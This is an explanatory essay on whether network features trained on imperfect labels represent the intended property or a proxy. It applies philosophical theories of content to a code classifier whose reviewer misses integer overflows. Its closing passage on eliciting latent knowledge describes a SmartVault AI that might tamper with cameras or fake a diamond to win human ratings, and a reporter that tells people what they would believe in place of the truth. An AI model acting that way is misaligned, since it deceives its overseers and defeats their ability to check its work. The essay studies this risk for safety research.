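# Do features trained on imperfect labels and feedback represent the intended property or a proxy?

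## Features, labels and two ways their content can be unclear

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs fit a training signal, which consists of labels, ratings or rewards supplied by people or automatic checks. During training, the network develops features, which are internal patterns of activity that respond to some property of the input. Philosophers of mind and AI safety researchers both ask what these features represent. This is hard to answer because a training signal usually tracks what the trainers care about only approximately, so a feature may represent the property they intended or another property that matched it during training.

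Suppose a network learns to flag faulty code from several thousand short programs, each marked "pass" or "fail" by one human reviewer. The reviewer is competent but never notices integer overflow, which happens when a calculation produces a whole number too large for the memory set aside for it. (In many programming languages, the result wraps round and becomes negative.) After training, researchers find a feature in the network that is active whenever the network passes a program. They might well name it "this code is fine", but it could represent correct code, code that this reviewer would pass, or code that is either correct or has an overflow.

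Such a blind spot is realistic. Most introductory courses teach binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range to search. The software engineer Joshua Bloch reported in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that even the version Jon Bentley had proved correct and tested in *Programming Pearls* was broken. The Microsoft blog post *does your binary search work* (2006) describes the fault: the program adds the low and high positions of the range, and the sum can exceed the largest integer the machine supports. With ordinary 32-bit integers, this takes a list of more than about a billion items, so a reviewer who reads the code and runs it on short lists will see nothing wrong.

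### How labels shape features

Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of trained networks, use "feature" loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses, including single neurons and directions in activation space (fixed weightings of the activity of many neurons). The word can also mean either the internal pattern or the thing in the world that the pattern represents, an ambiguity that *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces to confusing vehicle with content. It is clearer to use "feature" only for the pattern and "content" for what the pattern represents. The intended content is the property the trainers wanted the feature to represent, which for the "this code is fine" feature is correctness. A proxy content is another property that matched the intended one in the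 training signal, such as "code the reviewer would pass". The reviewer is the evaluator, the person or mechanism that produces that signal.

Training works by gradient descent. Suppose the network turns each program into a score *z*, and the score into a probability *p* that the program received a pass. The label *y* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A loss function measures how badly *p* fits *y*. For every weight *w*, the training procedure works out how the loss would change if *w* moved slightly, then moves *w* a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, the step is

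Δ*w* = η (*y* − *p*) ∂*z*/∂*w*,

where η is a small step size and ∂*z*/∂*w* is the sensitivity of the score to that weight. Now take a feature with activity *a* that feeds into the score through a weight *v*, adding *v* × *a* to it. When the reviewer has passed a program, *y* − *p* is positive and *v* grows in proportion to *a*. Weights earlier in the network, which control when the feature becomes active, shift by the same rule. After many thousands of steps the network has features that help to predict *y*.

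The formula has no term for whether the program works, which affects the step only through its influence on the reviewer's verdict. The same holds for ratings, which replace *y* as the number to predict, and for reinforcement learning, where an agent acts and receives a reward. In common methods, the higher the reward, the more likely the agent becomes to repeat the action. The formula isn't enough to predict which features a network will end up with. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that interpretability work has mostly described the mechanisms in trained networks and has done less to explain how and why they form.

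Better labels may not close the gap, because every label is still a record that somebody or something made. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) borrows a model from survey research and psychological testing that treats each label as a hidden true value plus a measurement error. Evaluators cannot observe some facts at all. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which developers train a system to answer questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. They have no measurements of sunshine, so their feedback on answers about sunshine cannot depend directly on whether the sun shone. Automatic checks have the same limitation. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes test sets for language models in which a format checker or a template marks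 a response as correct because it satisfies the rule used to build the test, even though the rejected response is better. Replacing a human reviewer with automatic tests would therefore only change the evaluator, and the labels would record that a program had passed those tests.

### The disjunction problem

The third reading of the code feature, "correct code or code with an overflow", raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem, which is to explain why a state means "A" and not "A or anything that triggers it in the way A does". Suppose someone looks out of the window at night, sees a cow and takes it for a horse. We would normally say that they had a false thought about a horse. On the simplest causal theory of meaning, however, a mental symbol means whatever reliably causes it. Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content* points out that, since cows that look like horses also cause the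 symbol, it must then mean "cow or horse", and the person has made no mistake. The theorist can explain away any error like this by adding its cause to what the symbol means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* credits Jerry Fodor with the best-known statement of the problem, in 1984, and reports no commonly agreed solution.

The online dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* applies the case to neural networks. In its example, an image generator has a pattern of activity for horses. Given a noisy picture of a cow at night, it activates the horse pattern and fills in a horse. A researcher who searches for a pattern that is active if and only if a horse is present will not find one, and may even conclude that the horse pattern has a mixed meaning, when in fact the network has made an error. Correlation alone cannot distinguish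 a pattern with a mixed meaning from a horse pattern activated by mistake. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make the same objection to using measured similarity between large models' internal activations as the basis for claims about what those models represent.

### The distal-content problem

It can also be unclear which link in a causal chain a state represents, which is called the distal-content problem. *Situated Neural Representations* (Piccinini, 2022) gives the example of someone looking at a flower in a garden. The flower causes a pattern of light, the light causes activity in the retina, and signals then travel along the optic nerve to the brain. The final brain state correlates with each of these stages, so why should it represent the flower and not the light or the retinal activity?

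For the code network the chain runs like this:

code works → code looks right → reviewer believes it works → reviewer writes "pass" → loss falls when the network predicts "pass"

The feature might represent whether the program is correct, whether it looks correct, whether the reviewer believes it is correct, the verdict the reviewer wrote, or, at the extreme, whatever keeps the loss low. On most programs these occur together, so the feature correlates with all of them.

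The parallel with the flower is imperfect because light and the retina come between the flower and the brain state every time someone sees a flower, whereas the reviewer's belief never comes between a program and the feature. The network processes the program text directly. The reviewer's beliefs and verdicts had their effect only during training, when they set the weights. So for trained networks, the question is largely whether a history of adjustment to a reviewer's verdicts makes a feature represent those verdicts. This makes teleosemantics especially relevant. It is a family of theories on which a state's content depends on its function, usually the effect for which selection favoured it.

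Philosophers often discuss both problems under the heading of disjunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does too, though it lists confusable causes and intermediate causes as separate test cases. For trained features, the two problems are worth separating because settling one can leave the other open. If we decide that the feature is about the code rather than the reviewer, we settle the question of distance, but we still have to choose between "correct" and "correct or overflowing". If the reviewer never erred and training included programs with overflows, the labels would give no support to "correct or overflowing". But "correct" and "what the reviewer would pass" would then match on every program, so the question of distance would stay open. A reviewer who misses overflows raises both questions, because the feature could represent either "correct or overflowing" or "what the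 reviewer would pass" instead of "correct".

In the example, the two proxies fit the reviewer's verdicts equally well. They come apart if the reviewer later takes a course and learns to spot overflows:

| Candidate content | Does it cover a program with an overflow? | Does it still, once the reviewer has learned to spot overflows? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code | No | No |
| Code the reviewer would pass | Yes | No |
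| Correct code or code with an overflow | Yes | Yes |

### Misrepresentation

A feature misrepresents when it is active on something outside its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a passer-by who mistakes a crumpled piece of paper blowing down the street for a cat. The paper is the target, the thing the passer-by's mental state is aimed at on that occasion, but the state's content is *cat*, so the state is in error. According to the entry, many philosophers consider the capacity for such errors essential to representation.

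We therefore have to decide what a feature's content is before we can count its errors. In the standard example, frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. If the state in the frog's brain means *fly*, a frog that snaps at some other dark speck has misrepresented it, but if the state means *small, dark, moving thing*, the frog has represented the speck correctly. Similarly, when the code feature is active on a binary search with an overflow, it is in error if its content is correctness. If its content is "what the reviewer would pass", the feature is accurate, and whoever took it for a sign of correctness made the mistake.

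The difference matters if a company wants to use the feature to check the reviewer's work. A feature for correctness that is sometimes wrong could still catch some of the bugs the reviewer misses, and better engineering might make it catch more. A feature for the reviewer's approval would be useless for this, and improving its accuracy would only make it agree with the reviewer more closely.

Some people don't accept that there is a fact about content beyond what a system does. A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* proposed that when a cow activates a horse neuron, the activation is mistaken only if it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a flashlight would show. If the observer expects brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal confidence, then "horse or cow at night" is an accurate description of the neuron. This proposal is testable, and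 it also applies to code. One could check whether the rest of the network, once the feature is active, predicts that the program will run properly or that a reviewer will approve it. However, the proposal assumes that the network makes such further predictions, and a classifier that only outputs pass or fail does not.

### Random and systematic error

How much room a proxy has depends on the kind of mistake in the labels. A tired reviewer who hits the wrong key makes a random error, one that nobody could predict from the program. Passing every overflow is a systematic error, because it follows a pattern that a network can learn. Chew and colleagues give a finer division. They write the error in the label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* as

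ε*ᵢⱼₜ* = β*ⱼ* + ρ*ᵢ* + σ*ᵢⱼₜ*,

where β*ⱼ* comes from the difficulty of the item, ρ*ᵢ* from stable tendencies of the annotator, and σ*ᵢⱼₜ* from passing circumstances such as fatigue or distraction. A bug that nearly every reviewer overlooks contributes to β*ⱼ*, and a reviewer's habitual leniency to ρ*ᵢ*. Only σ*ᵢⱼₜ* is random in the sense that matters here.

Systematic labelling errors carry over to new programs. A network can also memorise random errors in its training labels, but no rule computed from program text will reproduce those errors on new programs. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) compares the two kinds of error in a model that answers questions with fixed options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. The model was trained on 2,818 labels, some of them deliberately corrupted, and tested on 1,065 other items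 with uncorrupted labels. With no corruption in training, it got 86.9% of the test items right. Replacing 20% of the training labels with a randomly chosen wrong option lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while replacing 20% with the option most easily confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4. The larger drop is what one would expect if the model had partly learned the pattern in the errors. However, these are single runs on synthetic data, and Khan and Misri used the test items to pick the confusable options, which may exaggerate the gap. How far a given rate of systematic error favours one content over another has to be calculated.

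### Disagreement cases

A network that tracks correctness and one that tracks the reviewer's approval give the same answer on a correct program that the reviewer would pass, and on a program with a glaring bug. We can tell them apart by their behaviour only on disagreement cases, which are inputs where the intended property and the proxy differ. Examples are programs with overflows that the reviewer would miss, and correct programs in a style so odd that the reviewer would reject them.

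Ordinary testing tends to miss such cases because developers usually take the test labels from the same source as the training labels. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which models appeared to perform well even when up to 25% of the labels had been deliberately corrupted, as long as the training and validation sets contained the same errors. Likewise, a network that approved every overflow would get a perfect score on a test labeled by the same reviewer.

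Even behaviour on a disagreement case needs interpreting. If the network rejects programs with overflows although the reviewer passed similar ones in training, that is fairly good evidence against the feature representing approval. If it passes them, the feature may represent approval, or it may represent correctness but misfire on overflows, perhaps because the network never learned to recognise them. The feature may also track correctness without error while the readout, the later computation that turns it into an answer, copies the reviewer's habits. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this last possibility as a hypothesis about language models, whose internal features may track the truth while their outputs suit what an evaluator can currently observe. Passing a single overflow is therefore weak evidence for a proxy. Passing nearly all overflows while catching other equally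 subtle bugs is stronger evidence, though only examining the network's internal activity could show whether the proxy is in the feature or in the readout.

Two research problems in AI safety depend on cases where the intended property and a proxy differ. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report the information it has, including facts its evaluators cannot check (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its developers trained it for.

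## What theories of content say about trained features

Philosophers developed theories of content mainly to explain how states of a brain can be about things outside it. Most of these theories don't appeal to an interpreter, because the interpreter's own thoughts would then need explaining too. The theories also apply to the code feature from the reviewer example, but they differ on whether it represents correctness. This is because they differ on what determines a feature's content: what activates it, the history that produced it, how the rest of the system uses it, or how further learning would change it.

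### Correlation

On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the crude causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. This theory fails because of the disjunction problem. It gives the code feature the content "correct or overflowing", and it would add any other bug that activated the feature to that content.

Some theorists have tried to repair the account by saying that a state's content is fixed in special situations where only the right things can cause it. For the code feature, these situations could be programs that never add large numbers. If the feature catches all other bugs, it is active only on the correct programs in this set, so its content is "correct". But someone who favoured a different content could pick different programs, and correlation gives no reason to prefer either choice.

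Correlation also becomes a poorer guide as networks grow. Landau and Keren cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that the activations of larger models have more chance correlations with a property under study. When Gröger's team corrected for this, many of the similarities other researchers had reported between large models disappeared.

### Learning as recruitment

Teleosemantics offers a principled way to choose between the intended property and a proxy, because an item can have a function that it fails to perform. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood. Similarly, a state can have the function of carrying some information and fail to carry it, so it can misrepresent.

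Fred Dretske based his version on indication. A state R indicates a condition C only if C obtains and, given R and normal background conditions, the probability of C is one. A state therefore can't indicate a condition that doesn't obtain, so Dretske held that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner 2022) explains how learning confers such a function on Dretske's 1988 account. When an animal is rewarded for acting on an internal state that correlates with something in its surroundings, learning gives that state control over the action. The state then has the function of indicating the condition whose correlation with it explains why it gained that control. Gradient descent fits this account quite well. The weight connecting the code feature to the score grew because the feature tended to be active on programs that received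 a pass.

Buckner objects that Dretske never settled how closely a state must correlate with a property during learning to represent it. If the correlation must be perfect, the content is whatever the state correlated with perfectly, which is fairly determinate. But then the state cannot have been wrong while the animal was learning and can go wrong only in a different environment, whereas real learners make mistakes throughout training. If the correlation may be imperfect, such mistakes are possible, but the state will correlate imperfectly with many properties, and the theory needs some other way to choose among them.

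As an example with invented numbers, suppose the code feature was active on 1,000 training programs. Of these, 950 were correct, 40 had an overflow and no other fault, and 10 had other bugs that the network had not learned to recognise. The reviewer rejected those 10 and accidentally marked 5 correct programs "fail".

| Candidate content | Share of the 1,000 programs that fit it |
|---|---|
| Correct code | 95% |
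| Correct code or code with an overflow | 99% |
| Code the reviewer would pass when attentive | 99% |
| Code on which the reviewer wrote "pass" | 98.5% |

No candidate reaches 100%, so a strict standard gives the feature none of the four contents, while a looser standard allows all of them. Imperfect labels and learning therefore lead to the second horn of the dilemma. Even without this noise, the intended content would not fit best. If the reviewer made no mistakes and the feature ignored the 10 other bugs, both proxies would fit all the programs, while correctness would fit only 96% of them.

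Buckner argues that asking which correlation caused the recruitment, instead of comparing percentages, still does not single out one candidate. Reinforcement learning is sensitive only to how strongly stimuli correlate with rewards and punishments, and each candidate correlates with them to some degree. Dretske himself recognised that without a determinate function, anyone can explain away a system's errors by changing what it is supposed to indicate.

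Dretske also asked whether a state represents a distant condition or the nearby sign of it. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them toward magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can survive. A bar magnet held nearby will lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The bacteria's magnets could be misrepresenting where the oxygen-free sediment is, or correctly representing the local magnetic field. In 1986 Dretske proposed that a state represents the more distant condition only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect it, because then no fixed list of nearby signs could be the content instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers dispute whether this works. Even if it does, it would do little to settle what the code feature represents. The network might learn to use test results or crash reports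 as well as program text, but as long as the reviewer's verdicts determine which new signs it keeps, the feature could just as well be tracking the verdicts as correctness.

### What the users of a state need

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau put more weight on what uses a state than on what causes it. Vervet monkeys in Kenya respond to one of their alarm calls by looking up, which is useful when an eagle is near. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, concludes that the call means "eagle", even if clouds and low-flying aircraft often set it off. In general, a state's consumer (whatever responds to the state) behaves in a way that serves some end, and the state represents the condition that ensures this behaviour will achieve that end. Millikan considers the past occasions on which consumers succeeded in the way that led selection to preserve them. On her account, a state's content is what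 such states had to correspond to for that success. The frog's prey-catching system had to get food, so she takes the state that triggers the frog's tongue to mean "frog food here".

In the code network, the consumer is the readout, which responds to the feature by raising *p*, the predicted probability of a pass. If its end is to lower the loss, we can calculate what the feature must represent. The usual loss for yes-or-no labels is

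*L* = −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*).

Raising *p* lowers the loss when *y* = 1, because only the first term remains, and increases the loss when *y* = 0, because only the second term remains. So the condition that ensures success is *y* = 1, meaning that the reviewer wrote "pass", and on this reading the feature represents the reviewer's verdict.

This reverses the usual result for animals. Millikan's supporters argue that the frog's state cannot be about light or retinal images, because neither feeds the frog. For the network, the label has the role of the food, because training penalised the network for working programs that the reviewer rejected and rewarded it for broken ones that the reviewer passed.

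On Papineau's account, an eagle call still means "eagle" even if most calls are mistakes, because a false alarm only wastes a glance and the calls bring a benefit only when there is an eagle. But when the code feature was active on an overflowing program, the reviewer wrote "pass" and the loss fell. A systematic labelling error like this rewards the network's mistake in the same way as a correct answer. A random error doesn't, because the network can't predict it. Consumer theories therefore give a reason to expect that systematic errors will become part of a feature's content and random ones won't.

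Low loss may be the wrong goal to consider, because the real consumer is arguably the company that uses the network. If the company tried several networks and kept this one because the code the network approved ran well, then working software helps explain why the network is still in use, and correctness becomes the condition for success. This holds only if the company actually selected the network that way. If it compared the networks on more labels from the same reviewer, it selected again for agreement with the reviewer.

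Papineau's idea of a specific function also counts against the objection. A part's specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have when we treat it as a single part. The heart helps circulate oxygen, but its specific function is to pump blood. By the same reasoning, the readout's specific function would be to predict the label, while producing good software would be a function of the larger system.

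### Modest and ambitious contents

A frog's eyes cannot detect nutritional value, so some philosophers think that "frog food" overstates what the frog represents. On Karen Neander's theory, a sensory state represents C if selection favoured the system for producing that state in response to C. A second clause rules out causes that are too near, such as light. If the system responds to light as a means of responding to the object that reflects it, and not the other way round, the state represents the object. Selection can only favour a sensitivity that some ancestors had, and no frog's visual system was ever sensitive to nutrition, so on this theory the frog's state means "something small, dark and moving".

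Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, imaginary colour-blind creatures, supports modest contents of this kind. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that responds to red, which they enjoy, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory the state means "no snorf this way". Pietroski finds this absurd, because the kimu would walk toward a red flag in the middle of a crowd of snorf. Millikan accepts the result and replies that the properties a creature represents need not be the ones that cause its states.

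Other philosophers have proposed further contents for the frog's state. Nicholas Agar combines the visible and nutritional properties. Manolo Martínez appeals to the natural kind that explains why those properties occur together. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, accepts some vagueness. The proposals differ over what happens when a frog snaps at a small, dark pellet that someone has thrown past it:

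| Philosopher | Content of the frog's state | Is snapping at the pellet an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving frog food | Yes |
| Martínez | Fly | Yes |
| Shea | Something "flyish", with no fact about whether this means a flying insect or a nutritious flying object | Yes |

Neander's theory covers sensory states, so applying it to a code classifier is an extension. It would probably rule out the reviewer's verdict as the feature's content, because the network responds to program text and a verdict never activated the feature. The network might have become sensitive to overflows if the labels had trained it to, but the reviewer's labels did not. On this theory, the feature most naturally represents code without the kinds of fault the network learned to detect, or roughly "code that looks right".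 A binary search that overflows does look right, so the feature makes no error when it is active for one.

Shea objects that modest contents explain failure poorly. A toad that moves to a place full of small dark objects that are not flies will do badly, and a natural explanation is that it keeps mistaking them for prey. But if its state means only "small, dark and moving", it has made no mistake. The code feature raises the same difficulty. If a company releases a program that crashes on a very long list, it is true that the code looked right, but that leaves out what went wrong.

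Martínez's approach is more favourable to the intended content because it ties content to whatever makes the visible signs of good code occur together. Often this is plausibly the fact that the code works, since people who write working programs also tend to check inputs and handle unusual cases. On this view, the feature could represent correctness even though the labels were flawed.

However, Shea has a counterexample in which a rainforest frog spawns in small pools, almost all of them inside pitcher plants, and finds the pools by the look and smell of the plants. The plant explains why the look and smell occur together, but spawning succeeds because there is water, and a pool somewhere else would work equally well. Shea concludes that the frog represents water. For the code network, correctness is like the plant. It explains most of the passes, but the loss falls only if the reviewer wrote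 "pass".

### Feedback, history and Swampman

In Shea's own theory, an outcome is one of a system's "task functions" if it meets two conditions. The system must produce it robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in varied circumstances, and producing it must have contributed in the past to evolutionary success, to learning or to an organism's survival. An internal state can then represent the condition whose correlation with that state most directly explains how the system performs the task.

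Shea gives an example that is close to training on human approval. A child learns to clap because a parent smiles when it does. Shea says the clapping has the function of making the parent smile, whatever role evolution may play. By analogy, the code network has acquired the function of matching the reviewer's verdicts. The feature's correlation with those verdicts explains the network's success directly, while its correlation with correctness explains that success only through the reviewer. This favours the proxy "what the reviewer would pass". The other proxy, "correct or overflowing", has less support because Shea holds that arbitrary disjunctions rarely belong in causal explanations.

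Shea also allows task functions that come from deliberate design. Engineers built the code network to flag faulty programs, and that function favours correctness as the content. Shea sets design aside when explaining where content first comes from, because a designer's intentions already have content, but the network still has its designed function. It may therefore have two conflicting functions. Shea discusses a similar conflict in rats that learn to press a lever for electrical stimulation of the brain's reward centres, a learned function that doesn't help them survive. Shea thinks explanations that appeal to representation are still legitimate in such cases, but less useful.

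Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment poses a problem for all of these historical theories. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical copy of Davidson. The copy talks and behaves as Davidson would, but it has no evolutionary or personal history, so on standard teleosemantic theories its brain states are about nothing. Many people find that hard to believe. Neander and Millikan reply that intuitions about such a creature may be wrong, just as an intuition that water could exist without H₂O would be.

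Shea accepts the result for simple systems, but holds that a swamp system would begin to acquire content as soon as it learned from feedback, and that a swamp human might have contentful thoughts from the start for other reasons. Shea also argues that history is needed to separate success from failure. Two robots could arise by accident, one that reliably catches moving objects and one that reliably knocks them aside with the edge of its hand. If a random change then makes the first behave like the second, its present workings don't determine whether it is failing at its old task or succeeding at a new one. Likewise, passing an overflow is a failure only relative to something the network was supposed to do.

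Neural networks can produce a more realistic version of the puzzle. Suppose two teams train the same network on the same programs, none of which contains an overflow. One team uses labels from the reviewer and the other uses labels from a checker that never errs. If the reviewer happens to make no slips, all the labels agree. With the same starting weights and the same order of examples, the two trained networks are identical. Yet under a theory that ties content to the source of the feedback, one could have a feature that represents the reviewer's approval and the other a feature that represents correctness. Examining the weights or activations could not reveal the difference. A defender of such a theory can accept this, as Shea does for swamp systems, but anyone who uses a historical theory to interpret a network then needs records of where its labels came from.

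### Where error correction leads

Buckner instead defines a representation's content by its likely future revisions. Suppose a representation N currently responds to a set of cues F in an environment E. If properly functioning error correction revised N, it would most likely make N better at indicating some property F⁺ in E, and F⁺ is N's content. For example, Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a "big kitty". She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past abilities don't show that her concept meant *cat*. But children reliably learn to separate the two, so on Buckner's view her concept already meant *cat* when she made the mistake.

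The errors that drive this process must come from the learner's own predictions. A person who mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck expects it to quack and have feathers. When it doesn't, the person gives more weight to quacking and less to shape. No one has to tell the person that the object was a decoy. Each correction compares a present prediction with a present observation, which is Buckner's answer to the objection that the theory runs backwards in time. Frogs may keep snapping at pellets however often they are fooled. If so, they lack this kind of content, although Buckner allows that they may have a simpler kind.

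This theory does not straightforwardly cover the code feature. Buckner sets aside supervised learning, in which an outside signal indicates whether the system's answer was right, because a programmer or "oracle" then supplies what a theory of content should explain. The reviewer is such an oracle. If we extend the definition anyway, further training on the reviewer's verdicts would make the feature a better guide to those verdicts, so the verdicts would be its content. If the network instead learned to predict what programs do when they run, a binary search that crashed on a long list would produce a prediction error and push the feature toward representing correctness. That would happen only if training included lists long enough to cause the overflow.

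The commenter on the horse-and-cow dialogue relied on a similar idea, counting a state as mistaken only if it led to bad predictions. Buckner also requires that the system would revise the state in response to the failed prediction. A network whose weights no longer change can pass the first test but not the second, because it can make bad predictions but cannot learn from them.

Buckner's theory has the advantage of suggesting experiments. Researchers had long disputed whether animals represent what others can see or only the direction in which others are looking. In 2016 Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner trained ravens to watch through a peephole as someone hid food, and then to steal it. Later the ravens hid their own food while a peephole was open and a recording of another raven played in the next room. They guarded their food as they did when they could see a rival, although no eyes or head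 were visible. Buckner takes this as evidence that the ravens represented seeing, because they had connected a new sign to it, but some sceptics remain unconvinced.

A comparable test for the code network would add a new sign of correctness that the reviewer ignores, such as a log of failed runs, and check whether the feature comes to respond to it. The training signal would have to come from a source other than the reviewer, because the reviewer's judgments would not train the network to use the log.

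Before Buckner's paper appeared, Shea had given two reasons for not basing functions on the future. First, almost any outcome would be reinforced in some possible circumstances, so there would be too many functions. Second, a future benefit cannot explain why a system behaves as it does now, whereas a past one can. Buckner limits the first problem by counting only the most likely course of revision in the system's actual environment. But content still depends on what happens next. Revision could lead the same code feature to track approval in a company that keeps using the reviewer's labels, or correctness in one that switches to execution results.

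### Language models and deployment functions

A prior question for language models is whether their internal states are about anything beyond text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) adapt an older puzzle about computer symbols. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary can look up one string of characters after another without ever learning what any of them refers to. Language models use vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols, but these too may seem to be connected only to text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some models' states are about the world, particularly in models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers provide the reward. In their view, this training gives the models the kind of causal history with the world that meaning requires. They do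 not claim that the models understand anything, and they argue that having cameras or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning.

If they are right, a feature in a language model can be about the world, but that doesn't settle which part. Raters' opinions and the facts they rate are both parts of the world, and a history of feedback could connect a feature to either, just as the reviewer's labels could for code.

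In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) considers whether a model's content could instead come from structure it shares with the world. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that words for similar colours produce similar patterns of activity in language models, so relations among the patterns partly mirror relations among the colours. Williams argues that such mirroring is too common to establish representation. The model must also exploit it in a way that explains its success at some task. Otherwise the match with colours could be a coincidence, or a by-product of a match with something else, such as how people use colour words. That last possibility has the same form as the proxy problem, in which a feature may appear to match the intended property only because both match a third thing.

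In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives an account of representation that depends on neither a system's history nor its success. Yetman proposes four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a state to represent a feature *z* of the world or the input: the state carries information about *z*, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to *z*, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. Yetman rejects the link to success because someone who always holds a map upside down will reliably get lost, yet the map still represents the city. These conditions suit researchers who can study a network's activity but not its past. However, they do not determine whether the code feature represents correctness or approval, because the feature carries information about both and passing a program is behaviour related to both. Yetman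 takes no position on what language models represent.

A 2026 conference paper, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, argues for replacing training history with human purposes. A system has a "deployment function" to do X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. The function of a part of the system is whatever it contributes to that purpose, even if nobody knows the part exists. The paper's example is Roman marine concrete, which lasts in seawater because of microscopic mineral plates. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but because they wanted durable concrete, the minerals had the function of forming those plates. Likewise, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if its training task was to predict the next word.

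This account most readily gives the code feature the intended content. The company uses the network to flag faulty programs, and the feature contributes by carrying information about correctness. When the feature is active on a program with an overflow bug, it therefore misrepresents that program as correct. The paper argues that this account suits interpretability research, which aims to explain how well a model does what people now use it for, regardless of what its training rewarded.

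However, this account implies that the feature's content would change if the company began using the same network to predict which programs the reviewer would pass, even if its weights stayed the same. Knowing that the feature represents correctness in this sense also isn't reassuring, because it could still miss every overflow the reviewer misses. It is correct to call each miss a malfunction, but doing so doesn't help the company catch it.

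### What argument leaves open

A feature does not necessarily represent a person's opinion just because that person supplied the labels, since theories based on causes, intended use or future learning can all give another answer. These arguments have not produced agreement on which theory to apply, and what the code feature represents depends on the theory.

There may also be no precise fact about whether a feature represents the intended property or a proxy. Shea expects simple systems to have somewhat indeterminate contents, because they lack the parts that would make finer distinctions matter. Bergman (2021), cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares the frog's case to ordinary vagueness. A small classifier with one feature and one readout may have indeterminate content in much the same way as the frog.

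Larger networks could be different. Shea suggests as a rule of thumb that incompatible states of a system should normally get different contents if they affect later processing differently. The same reasoning counts, more weakly, against giving two separate features the same content. Suppose a network had one feature that was inactive on overflowing programs and another that was active on everything the reviewer would pass, and used the two for different purposes. It would then be hard to deny that the network distinguished correctness from approval. Philosophy can explain why such a finding would matter, but we can only learn whether networks develop two features or one by training them on flawed labels and examining them.

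## Eliciting latent knowledge: a reporter that translates or one that simulates a human

A network could have one feature that tracks the truth and another that tracks what its evaluators believe, and still use the second to answer questions. Christiano and colleagues' 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center, on eliciting latent knowledge, centers on this possibility. They used a thought experiment because they were worried about models that understand much more than their evaluators, and the models of the time were too weak for useful experiments.

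### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera, many other sensors and so many moving parts that only an AI can operate it. The AI is built around a network called the predictor, which takes some camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the video that the camera would record next. People rate some of these videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions with the best predicted rating.

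The people judge a plan only by its video, because the actions are too complicated to follow. The search may therefore choose a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or feeds the camera a false picture. Extra cameras would make this harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on people installing sensors faster than an AI can find ways round them.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, because it could hardly predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft unless its internal activity reflected whatever keeps the picture there. The paper therefore adds a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's computation about what is happening in the vault and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

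Training the reporter requires correct answers, which people can supply only when they understand what happened. The simplest strategy is to train it on cases where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering it attempts is obvious, in the hope that the reporter will also answer honestly when a stronger AI acts in ways nobody can follow.

### Two reporters with the same training score

To work out what this training might produce, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a set of variables, or nodes, joined by arrows that show which depend on which. Each value of a node has a probability given the values of the nodes it depends on. The predictor sets the nodes for the footage so far and the planned actions to their known values, then calculates the probabilities of the values of all the other nodes, including those for the next stretch of video.

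The people have their own Bayes net, with different nodes. The predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there, while the people might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country".

One possible reporter, the direct translator, maps the predictor's nodes onto the human ones. It looks through the points in space, finds the diamond and sets the human node to match. The other, the human simulator, uses only the video and the actions, and infers what a person who saw them would conclude. If *s* is the predictor's whole internal state, *v* the video and *a* the actions, the two compute

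direct translator: answer = *g*(*T*(*s*))

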